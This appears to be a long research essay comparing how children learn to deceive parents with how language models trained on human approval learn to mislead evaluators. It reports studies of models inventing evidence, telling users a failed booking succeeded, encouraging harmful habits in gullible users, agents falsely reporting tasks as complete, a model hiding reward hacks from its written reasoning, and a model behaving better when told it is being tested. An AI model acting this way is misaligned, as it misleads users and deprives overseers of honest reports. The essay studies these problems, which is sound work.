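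Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained it on scores from a reward model, which they fitted either to people's judgments of similar arguments or to votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

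New evaluators then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. The last two columns of the table cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
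|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, so most of the extra approval was unearned. When the reward was based on judgments of similar arguments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

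The evaluators used all their time on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. The model's wrong arguments had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more believable. Its incorrect programs often passed tests that the evaluators had written and the model had never seen, so it had evidently learned something general about what people check.

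### A judge who hadn't read the story

Researchers widely cited this result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training differed from ordinary RLHF more than it had appeared to.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, but the training code cut the passages to about a tenth of that length. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same option, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

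They then trained a newer model that could read the whole passage and reason before answering, using a reward model that could read the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The missing text explains a good deal, but probably not everything. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the written reasoning must have made some difference. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained only the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming result may have a similar weakness, since the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited how long a program could be. The length limit could have made the programs denser and harder for people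 to check.

Wen's team stands by its conclusion in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique. The team argues that real evaluators can't check long documents in a few minutes either, and that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts. The first point is fair, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read one of these passages. But the human evaluators could at least search the passage, which the reward model couldn't do.

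The two papers support a narrower conclusion than the one in the original title. Approval training taught a model to be convincing when the model usually couldn't find the right answer and its judge couldn't recognize one, but the same kind of training mostly taught the model to answer correctly when both model and judge could read the story.

### Users who are easy to influence

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had already helped produce evidence that training on approval can lead to manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on a thumbs up or thumbs down from users simulated by another language model, rather than on the judgments of paid raters.

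The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to exploit whatever the users rewarded. In one setting, the model tried and failed to book a ticket, but the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug, and rated the conversation better if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

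The booking model gave users a false belief about the past, while the advice model changed what they chose to do and therefore the experience they were rating. The researchers admit that the advice setting was unrealistic.

Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also used a mix of two kinds of user in therapy-like conversations. Most preferred sound advice. A few, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the model wasn't told that they were gullible.

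Such a change is hard to notice in averages. Suppose susceptible users approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. If they make up 2% of users, a model that learns to encourage only them raises its overall approval by 1.4 percentage points. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. In the actual experiment, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

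The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model began talking users out of booking, which is harder to recognize as deception.

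When the researchers let the therapy model reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of a plan to deceive people for their benefit, because the researchers hadn't trained the model on written reasoning, and the model sometimes misread the user's situation to reach the rewarded conclusion. They compare its reasoning to the way people find reasons for what they already want to do.

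Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general.

The main weakness of the experiment is that no real users took part. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) partly addresses this by using real people's ratings of their conversations with an AI assistant. The researchers flagged interactions with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", roughly those in which relying on the assistant could weaken people's own judgment. Users gave a thumbs up to these interactions more often than to interactions overall. Training on such ratings could therefore reward a model for harmful influence. The finding doesn't show that any developer's training has done so, and people may have felt differently about these conversations later.

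### Agents that report on their own work

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and then report back. The person reading the report often hasn't seen what the agent did, so the agent can hide a failure just by leaving it out.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to find what they needed and reported success anyway. In one log, an agent looking up a drug dose recorded that it had found none and then gave a definite answer. In the worst cases, agents wrote entire medical records or policy reports, saved them under the names of the files they were supposed to download, and analyzed them as if they were real. The logs make an honest mistake unlikely. But these examples don't show how common the behavior is, because the researchers picked them to illustrate it.

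*DecepEval* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. It compares agents in neutral conditions with agents under added pressure, such as from an evaluation, and finds more deception under pressure in all three tasks. One agent had to revoke a set of login credentials. It correctly noted that it couldn't reach the system and didn't know whether the credentials still worked, then reported the job as complete.

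The agent in that case understood what had gone wrong despite the pressure. It could mislead the reader without a detailed theory of the reader's mind. It only needed to predict that "completed" would be received better than "unknown", and the reader couldn't check the claim without access to the system.

### Whether knowledge causes manipulation or only permits it

Ding and colleagues gave knowledge to children who already had a reason to lie. Williams and colleagues started with a model that could presumably already tell a dependent user from an independent one, since its input included descriptions of the users. It gave both sound advice, and began to exploit the difference only after the ratings rewarded it for doing so. Adding knowledge of the evaluator can therefore produce more manipulation, but only when the learner also has something to gain from it.

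The learner's goal affects the kind of lie. After lessons about other people's minds, three-year-olds lied to win candy from a researcher, and nine-year-olds lied about liking a garbage bag, presumably to be kind or polite. In other studies, children who understood people better were less dishonest. O'Connor and Evans found that preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores were less likely to cheat in a guessing game, according to *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* cites a study in which young adolescents with better theory of mind were more likely to lie only occasionally and to tell kinder lies.

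Thinking about the evaluator can also make a learner more honest. Children deceived less after an adult gave them permission to deceive, and one explanation PsyPost gives is that they suspected a secret test of their honesty. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases, the honesty may depend on what the learner thinks the evaluator wants.

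Manipulation doesn't always require much knowledge of the person being manipulated. "Planning theory of mind" is the ability to use what someone believes and wants to work out how to influence them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tested models for this ability with a multi-step persuasion game, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that models can persuade people without it. The models that Wen and colleagues trained knew nothing about the individuals who would judge them, but still got them to accept more wrong answers. Hiding who the judges are could stop a model from singling out gullible users, but it could still learn arguments that work on most people.

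## What strengthens or weakens the pressure

A father whose son keeps blaming the dog for things he breaks could punish breakages more severely, praise confessions, or warn the boy that he checks every story. The boy no longer has an incentive to lie if telling the truth becomes at least as rewarding as blaming the dog. But if blaming the dog still works whenever his father believes it, he may learn to lie more convincingly.

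A learner benefits from predicting its evaluator when the best behavior depends on who is judging and the learner has a usable clue to who that is. Parents and developers can therefore alter this incentive by changing the rewards or what the learner knows about them. They can also, often unintentionally, change only what they themselves see.

### Punishing children who get caught

In 2011 Victoria Talwar of McGill University and Kang Lee published a comparison of two schools in West Africa. The children were three and four years old and lived in the same neighborhood, according to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011). Church, summarizing the study for the University of Florida, writes that one school hit children with a stick, slapped them or pinched them for misbehaving, while the other used time-outs and reprimands.

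The researchers used the peeking test, in which an adult leaves a child alone with a hidden toy and later asks whether the child looked. Among children caught looking by a hidden camera, 94% of those from the punitive school denied it, compared with 54% of those from the other school. The children from the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie.

Some simple algebra shows how harsh punishment can encourage denial. Let *P* be the punishment a child expects for peeking, *L* the extra punishment for lying about it, and *q* the chance that the adult believes a denial. Confessing costs *P*. Denying costs nothing if the adult believes it and *P* + *L* if not, so denial is the better bet when

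(1 − *q*)(*P* + *L*) < *P*

which means that *q* must exceed *L*/(*P* + *L*). If lying doubles the punishment, denial pays only when adults believe it more than half the time. If the school then makes the punishment for peeking four times as severe and leaves the extra punishment for lying alone, a 20% chance of being believed is enough. With no punishment for peeking, denial can't pay at all.

Raising both punishments in proportion does not change the threshold, but it makes each improvement in *q* more valuable. A child who faces a beating has more to gain from learning what adults can find out and which stories they believe than a child who faces a time-out. Punishment also reduces the incentive to misbehave, but this effect is smallest for the children who lie best.

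Talwar and Lee didn't assign children to the schools. Parents who chose the punitive one may have been harsher at home too, or different in other ways. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* (2014) describes a later experiment that avoids this problem by controlling whether a child expected to be punished. Of 372 children aged four to eight, 251 peeked. Children were less likely to tell the truth if they feared punishment than if the researcher appealed to their wish to please an adult or to do the right thing.

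Telling a child that the truth will please you changes the incentive by rewarding confession. It also relies on the same wish for approval that leads children to flatter.

### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released.

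During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and not mentioned 11. By the end there would have been 126 hacks, of which it would have mentioned 80 and not mentioned 46. Anyone counting only the hacks it mentioned would have seen a 10% drop, even though the total had risen.

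In a comparable run, once the penalty no longer applied to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about hacking. It may not have caused the extra hacking, since reinforcement learning can produce that without a penalty.

As in the punitive school, the model's penalty depended partly on what the evaluator could see, and hiding the misbehavior was a way to avoid it. But the children answered a direct question falsely, and they presumably knew that they had peeked. The model only left something out, which is closer to concealing a misdeed than to lying about it.

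The model also doesn't need any idea of a reader to leave the shortcut out of its written reasoning, since training makes words rarer if reasoning that contains them scores worse. The shortcut may also have become a habit that the model no longer needed to work out in writing. Other models could hide their reasoning more deliberately. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still outscored all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning.

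The model evidence is better than the school evidence in one respect, because Google could follow the same model through training and compare it with a similar run. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy keeps the signs of cheating visible but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. To remove it, developers have to fix the flaw that lets a shortcut score well.

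### Praise for being smart

Praise can also encourage cheating by giving children more to lose if they fail. In *Praising Young Children for Being Smart Promotes Cheating*, Li Zhao, Gail Heyman and colleagues (2017) had 300 three- and five-year-olds play a guessing game with cards. The experimenter told some children they were smart, told others they had done very well this time, and didn't praise the rest. She then asked them not to peek at the cards and left them alone. The children she had called smart were more likely to peek than those in either other group.

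Telling a child that she is smart gives her a reputation she could lose on her next guess, whereas "You did very well this time" praises only a guess she has already made.

Zhao, Heyman and colleagues tested this idea in *Telling Young Children They Have a Reputation for Being Smart Promotes Cheating*, with 323 children of the same ages. Children who were told they had a reputation for being smart cheated more than children who were told about an irrelevant reputation or none, so the effect probably doesn't come from flattery in general. The children had promised not to cheat, so those who peeked broke their word to look as smart as people supposedly thought they were.

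In these experiments, the praise gave children more reason to peek. Peeking was no harder to detect than before, but a wrong guess now threatened their reputation. Praising one performance didn't have this effect, though children still benefited from guessing right.

### Stories in which honesty wins approval

In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues tried to make honesty the way to win approval. They gave 268 children aged three to seven the chance to peek at a toy, then read each child a story before asking whether they had peeked. Hearing about Pinocchio, whose nose grows when he lies, or the boy who cried wolf, who comes to a bad end, made children no more likely to confess than hearing about a tortoise and a hare.

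Hearing the story of George Washington and the cherry tree made children more likely to tell the truth. In the story, the young Washington admits that he chopped down his father's tree, and his father praises him for his honesty. When researchers rewrote the story to stress the bad consequences of lying, it no longer worked. The children already had reason to fear punishment, but they learned from the original story that an adult might be pleased with a confession.

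*Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* used a similar game in which children could win a prize by guessing three toys from their sounds. The third sound had nothing to do with the toy, so a child was unlikely to guess the toy without peeking. The prize gives the child a reason both to peek and to lie about it, which makes the game a harder test of honesty than one with nothing to win.

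A story changes what a child expects an adult to do, but not what the adult will do. If the adult then punishes confessions or rewards lies, the child should eventually notice. The story of George Washington and his father takes only a few minutes to read, and a parent has years to confirm or contradict it. Behaviorist Book Club summarizes a small study that repeated Lee and colleagues' story and instruction in a situation where lying brought a better reward than honesty. The effects were temporary, inconsistent or absent.

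Højmark and colleagues' invented documents likewise changed only what o3 believed its grader rewarded. A checkpoint that kept its promise because of these documents would probably stop keeping it if it were then trained with a grader that rewarded breaking it.

### Telling a model how easily its evaluator is swayed

Developers could use a model's tendency to model its evaluator instead of suppressing it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training prompt with a description of the evaluator's weakness. When people later use the model, the label describes an evaluator without that weakness. The hope is that the model will produce responses this better evaluator would rate highly, even though no such evaluator took part in the training.

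They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem and asks the model to check it. The answer is wrong about half the time, and the model may reply only that the user is correct or incorrect. The reward depends on *s*, the evaluator's suggestibility:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
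| Right | The larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The label showed *s* as a percentage of its maximum, so an *s* of 1 appeared as 67%.

When the user is wrong, a correction earns 1 and agreement earns *s*, which also averages 1. A model that can't see *s* therefore does equally well by being honest or by flattering everyone, and flattery doesn't require it to work out the sum. A model that can read the label does best by correcting the user when *s* is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1. This earns an average of 1.125 on wrong answers, because half of the evaluators give 1 for a correction and the other half give an average of 1.25 for agreement. With the label, the model therefore earns more by modeling the evaluator, which means endorsing a false sum for half of the wrong answers.

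Harris and colleagues then set the label to 0%, which describes an evaluator who gives nothing for false agreement. The lowest label in training had been 33%. Each trained version's figures are averages over nine runs:

| Version of the model | Wrongly agreed | Judged the answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
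| Trained with accurate labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The original model's two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that it told nearly everyone they were correct and that all its mistakes came from agreeing with people who were wrong. Training without labels changed almost nothing, as one would expect when honesty and flattery receive the same reward. Shuffled labels had just as little effect, so the extra text in the prompt can't explain the improvement.

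With accurate labels, the model learned to follow the label in six of the nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three. If it still wrongly agreed on about 48% of problems in those three runs, the average implies that it did so on only about 8% in the other six.

The incentive to flatter remains, and the model has become better at responding to it. Its false agreement rose again as the label described more suggestible evaluators. Evaluation-Conditioned Training relies on the model treating the label as accurate, so anyone who can change the label can bring the flattery back. The agreement penalty derived for RLHF would instead cancel the reward for agreeing during training.

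Harris and colleagues consider that a model might work out which real evaluators produced the labels and ignore a description of one that doesn't exist. They reply that a model unsure how it is being judged has reason to use any information it gets. They also accept that labels will be imperfect, but argue that describing flawed feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. That seems right in general, though the addition task makes describing feedback look easier than it is. The researchers knew *s* exactly because they had invented the evaluators, and nobody knows the equivalent number for a real rater.

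In their other experiment, the remedy worked only partly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on slanted political texts, each labeled with one of four viewpoints from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for an unbiased evaluator's view. The model treated opposing sides evenly in 82.0% of cases before this training, 64.8% after it, and 49.8% after the same training without labels. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the decline.

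Some recent models respond to a statement about the evaluator even without this kind of training. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut this to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

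This was a quick test in one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, the line didn't make the shortcut any less rewarding. A developer who saw only the 7% would have a poor idea of what the model does when nobody announces a test. In some solutions to other tasks, the model misreported the numbers in its own code. The grader flagged these solutions as cheating, which peralice thought was a mistake until looking more closely.

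### When affection depends on performance

A parent's affection can matter far more to a child than a sticker or a stranger's praise. Some parents show more affection when a child meets their expectations and less when she doesn't, which psychologists call "conditional regard."

The answer most likely to win approval stays the same however much the learner values approval. In the earlier worked example, agreeing with a believer raised the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, whatever approval was worth. The value matters when approval competes with something else the learner cares about. Suppose that saying something false causes a child 6 units of discomfort and that approval is worth *W* units to her. She will agree with the believer if 0.3*W* is more than 6, so she stays honest unless approval is worth more than 20 units. Her mother's approval might be worth that much to her even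 if an acquaintance's isn't.

RLHF has an exact counterpart. Multiplying every reward by four has the same effect on the ideal trained model as cutting the penalty strength β to a quarter. In the example about the capital of Australia, this would raise agreement from 29% to 65% without any change in the raters' preferences.

The best-known evidence on conditional regard comes from Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Edward Deci (2004), in *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*. They asked college students how much their parents' affection had depended on things like succeeding at school and in sport and controlling their emotions. Students who remembered more conditional affection tended to do more of what their parents had wanted, but they also reported more inner compulsion and more resentment toward their parents.

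If the students' memories are accurate, conditional regard strengthens the incentive to please and can also hide the harm it does, because a mother can see her son's good marks more easily than his resentment. The inner compulsion also suggests that some children adopt the parent's standard and apply it to themselves, a little like the simulated learner that kept supplying its caregiver's rewards after the caregiver had gone. Such a child may work hard with nobody watching, so obedience alone doesn't show that she is still trying to predict anyone's judgment.

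But students who already resent their parents may remember them as less loving than they were. Parents may also have made their affection more conditional in response to a difficult child. And because the students reported both how their parents had treated them and how they felt about it, a gloomy outlook could have made all their answers more negative and produced a correlation by itself.

Assor, Roth and Deci also didn't measure whether the students had studied their parents' reactions or lied to them. Children should have less incentive to hide a bad school report if their parents stay affectionate after seeing one. To test whether these children do hide less, researchers would need to follow families over time and record what the children conceal, rather than ask them about it years later.

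## Where the comparison between children and models fails

A girl who hides a bad school report from her mother and a model that leaves a shortcut out of its written reasoning both avoid an evaluator's disapproval. But the girl may feel ashamed even before her mother finds out. She also has to live with her mother afterward, and she wants other things besides her mother's approval. Children still have an incentive to predict their evaluators, but these differences change what they gain by deceiving them, which of their standards they keep once the evaluators are gone, and how far parenting can serve as a guide to training models.

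### Approval that a child only imagines

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes that most people have an innate brain signal he calls Approval Reward. Suppose a man and his friend Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. The signal makes him feel good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems unhappy. He comes to want Zoe to like him and to like what he is doing.

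The signal also fires when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes suspects this kind of reward arrives thousands of times a day. He thinks it explains why people seek credit, avoid blame, and take pride in following a rule even when nobody is watching.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following rules. Every reward the robot got depended on her noticing, so he expects it to develop something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules", along with a readiness to deceive her, even if she hopes it will come to value the rules. In his account, the human signal responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, so the man can't hide a misdeed from the part of his brain that produces the signal, even if he hides it from Zoe.

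If Byrnes is right, the difference affects how much a learner gains by concealment. Take the boy deciding whether to deny that he broke a cup. With *P* as the punishment for breaking it, *L* as the extra punishment for lying and *q* as the chance that his father believes him, denial paid when *q* exceeded *L*/(*P* + *L*). Now suppose that lying also makes the boy feel bad by an amount *G*, whatever his father believes. Denial pays only if

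*G* + (1 − *q*)(*P* + *L*) < *P*

which means that *q* must exceed (*L* + *G*)/(*P* + *L*). When lying doubles the punishment, a lie that feels half as bad as the punishment for the cup raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. If it feels fully as bad, lying can't pay however gullible his father is, and a better understanding of his father's beliefs won't make him a more successful liar.

Young children often behave more like the robot than like Byrnes's proud adults. Toddlers pressed the remote the experimenter had disapproved of once she had turned away. Far fewer preschoolers waited for an extra treat when the researcher wouldn't know they had left. These results suggest that imagined disapproval affects children of that age much less than real disapproval does. They don't refute Byrnes, since a child who sees nothing wrong with leaving early has no reason to feel ashamed.

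### Is the drive innate?

Byrnes hypothesizes a brain circuit involving cells in the hypothalamus. His evidence that the drive is innate is mostly behavioral. Children show it early, people differ in how much they care about fitting in, and most can't stop caring about admiration even when it will bring them nothing.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes a related view, that humans genetically inherit mental and motivational mechanisms specialized for processing rules. She proposes a cultural-evolutionary account instead, which starts from behavior such as complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. Approval Reward responds to other people's feelings and isn't specialized for rules, so her criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But if culture can supply much of the motivation to follow norms, a model trained on that culture's writing may differ less from a child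 than Byrnes thinks.

One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that the drive might not need to be innate. Nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, so doing what the community approves of is a sensible rule of thumb. Someone who tips in a restaurant he will never visit again is following a habit that may help him in ways he can't predict. A sufficiently intelligent AI might adopt the same rule by reasoning.

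Byrnes replied that he used to follow a rule of wearing boots in the snow. Now that he understands the reason for the rule, he sometimes leaves the boots at home, and he does better than if he always wore them. An AI that understood why pleasing people usually helped would likewise stop doing it when it didn't help. This strong reply ties the danger to how well the learner models its evaluators. In the earlier example of evaluators who believed a false claim, telling everyone the truth earned the most reward only while the learner was bad at guessing what they believed. Without an internal penalty for lying, honesty that rests on a rule of thumb may last only until the learner gets better at guessing what people believe.

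### Changing whose approval counts

An inner evaluator can also be corrupted. Another reader described deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character. They wrote that they had been "pathologically selfless", but afterwards felt proud of doing things that benefited themselves and found that some of their old emotional reactions had gone. This is one person's account of their own mind, but it shows a way to avoid the imagined disapproval that discourages lying. The boy with the broken cup could replace his imagined father with an older cousin who admires a good lie.

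A third reader asked whose approval would matter to an AI that had this drive. People can tell what birds like and dislike but don't care whether birds approve of what they do, and an AI might regard people the same way. Byrnes lists circumstances in which the signal fails between humans, such as when someone regards the other person as an enemy or as unimportant. He has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in a very capable AI, though he knows of no proof that it couldn't.

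The concept may also be too broad. Byrnes says that someone saving up for a car is usually enjoying approval already, by telling friends about the plan or imagining their admiration. A reader objected that a drive that explains saving for a car could explain almost anything. The objection is fair in this case, because many people save simply to have a car. Pride in unobserved honesty is a better test of the concept, since a wish for anyone's actual approval can't easily explain that pride.

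### Imitating people who want approval

Byrnes isn't surprised that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learn largely by imitating humans, who do have it. Some researchers find this reassuring, while others think the resemblance is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence. He is more definite that AI systems that rely on reinforcement learning instead of imitation will have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it in, and that nobody yet knows how to do that.

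RLHF rewards approval, and one reply called it "basically pure Approval Reward training" and described sycophancy as the result of overdoing it. That description is partly right, but the reward model scores the answer, much as the robot's owner rewards what she notices. Pretraining supplies many examples both of honest people and of people who want to look honest. A model that imitates the first kind and one that imitates the second can write the same answer when a rater is checking, and the reward then strengthens both equally.

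Developers could try to reward a model's thoughts too. Google did something like this by accident in the small training run it disclosed with Gemini 4 Argon. A penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning, and the model left a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned. Written reasoning is still output, and the model can leave things out of it, whereas a girl who tells nobody about her school report still has the thought that makes her ashamed.

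Another way to separate honesty from looking honest is to change how the learner chooses its actions. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes an idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s. An approval-directed agent does only what its supervisors would want it to do, and they wouldn't want it to lie to them. An answer that fools a supervisor into approving it would earn a high rating in RLHF, but an approval-directed agent wouldn't give that answer.

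The post warns that making an AI approval-directed is much harder than it sounds. A reply questions whether people who act on what a respected friend would want prove that it is possible. If being approval-directed makes an AI somewhat less capable, and people face the same trade-off, then these people don't prove that anyone can avoid the loss of ability.

### When the caregiver leaves

Parents can't follow a child through life, so their approval can have a lasting effect only if it changes the child in a way that persists without them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated one way this could happen. Their learner moves around a small grid with obstacles and a green square. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 points for reaching the square. Even an eight-step walk takes away only 0.36 points, so the learner still gains by going to the square.

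The caregiver leaves after 6,000 attempts. From then on, a learner loses points for walking and gains none for reaching the square, so an ordinary learner does best by not walking. Its success rate quickly fell to zero.

A second learner had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action while she was there. Once she had gone, the learner used the predictions in place of her rewards:

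total reward = *E* + *C* × *S* + (1 − *C*) × *I*

Here *E* is the reward or penalty from the environment, *S* is the caregiver's reward, *I* is the predicted reward, and *C* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. This learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver stayed.

The predicted rewards also helped the learner adapt to new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and then moved them to grids with five. A learner that kept practicing with its own predicted rewards did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as one that still received the real rewards. A network that only has to recognize a good outcome can handle a new grid more easily than one that has to produce the whole route.

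In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's way to the green square, and the caregiver gave the reward when that player reached the square. The learner discovered that it had to move the boulder. After the caregiver left, the learner with predicted rewards kept helping in new grids, while the ordinary learner stopped.

The learner's internal model of the caregiver can be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained this model on a twelfth of the usual data, the learner's predicted rewards rose after the caregiver had gone, but the learner reached the square less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the faulty model scored highly. Since the caregiver was gone, the learner was exploiting an error in the model rather than deceiving anyone.

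Each doubling of the number of rewards the learner had seen cut the stand-in's prediction error by a factor of about ten. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this bears on how long childhood should last, because a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more piece of feedback is smaller than the burden of providing it.

They also compare the predicted rewards with the reward model in RLHF. The two networks do the same job during training, but the learner keeps its network afterwards, whereas a developer's reward model isn't part of the chatbot that people use, and the chatbot doesn't normally go on learning from it. In this respect the chatbot is closer to the copy that stopped learning when the caregiver left. It won't unlearn the behaviour it was taught, because nothing is training it, but it also has no separate standard from which to learn new behaviour. The likeness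 is loose, since a language model has been trained on enough text to handle far more new situations than a learner in a grid.

These simulations show what internalized approval could do, but they don't test whether children learn this way. The simulated caregiver's rewards also always matched what she wanted. If a mother enjoys flattery and rewards it, a stand-in trained on her rewards would predict that flattery is good, and her daughter might keep flattering people long after leaving home.

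### A few people who remember

A child's main evaluators are a few people who will still be in the child's life next year. They find things out, such as when they discover the pieces of a broken cup under the sofa, and they remember them.

Suppose a flattering lie raises a boy's chance of his father's approval today by 30 percentage points. If the father later finds out, he trusts the boy less, and the boy's chance of approval is 5 points lower in each of their next 20 encounters. Those losses total 100 points, so the lie helps the boy on balance only if the chance of discovery is below 30%. A rater who will never encounter the model again can't lower its later ratings in this way. She may learn the next day that the answer was false, but by then the developer already has her rating.

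Forgiveness can strengthen or weaken the son's incentive to lie. If the father gets over the lie after six encounters, the son loses only 30 points when caught, so he gains by lying unless his father is certain to find out. But a father who readily forgives a broken cup gives his son less reason to lie about it. The overall effect depends on whether the father forgives the fault more easily than the lie.

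A father who has believed two of his child's made-up stories may start to doubt the third. A program that scores a model's answers doesn't remember past answers or become suspicious of them. If the model finds a gap in the program's checks, answers that exploit it will keep scoring well until a developer notices and closes the gap.

A lasting relationship also makes it more worthwhile to understand one person. A boy who works out what makes his father laugh can use that knowledge for decades, whereas training on strangers' ratings mostly rewards a model for learning what raters have in common. Chatbots that store information about their users are an intermediate case. They can learn a good deal about one person, but that person may have no way of checking their answers.

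Long relationships may explain where the wish for approval came from. In the replies to his post, Byrnes accepted a reader's suggestion that life is a long game in which reputation matters. In prehistoric Africa, people who liked a man would have wanted him around and gone along with his plans. Byrnes thinks that wanting approval for its own sake worked better than working out when it was useful and seeking it only then, because people are unreliable planners. He compares this to pain. People who can't feel it are often careless about injuries, even though they know the damage will matter later. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner likewise argue that adopting other people's goals spares a learner long-range planning that it couldn't manage.

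Another reader argued that the best way to seem good was to be good, because a pretense is so hard to keep up for years. Someone answered that nobody knows about the impostors who were never exposed. The argument therefore depends on pretense being discovered, which is likely when people live together for years but not when someone gives a single anonymous rating. A model's training may lack the pressure that pushed human beings toward sincerity. Developers could supply some of that pressure by asking people to rate advice again after they have seen how it turned out.

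### Wanting things besides approval

Approval also competes with more motives in a child than in a model. One critic of Byrnes's post listed curiosity, playfulness and "the desire to be known rather than merely approved of". Byrnes agrees that approval is only one of dozens of innate drives. A girl absorbed in a noisy game may know that her grandmother disapproves and carry on anyway. As she grows up, she can also choose new evaluators by making friends or leaving home, and her grandmother's approval matters less.

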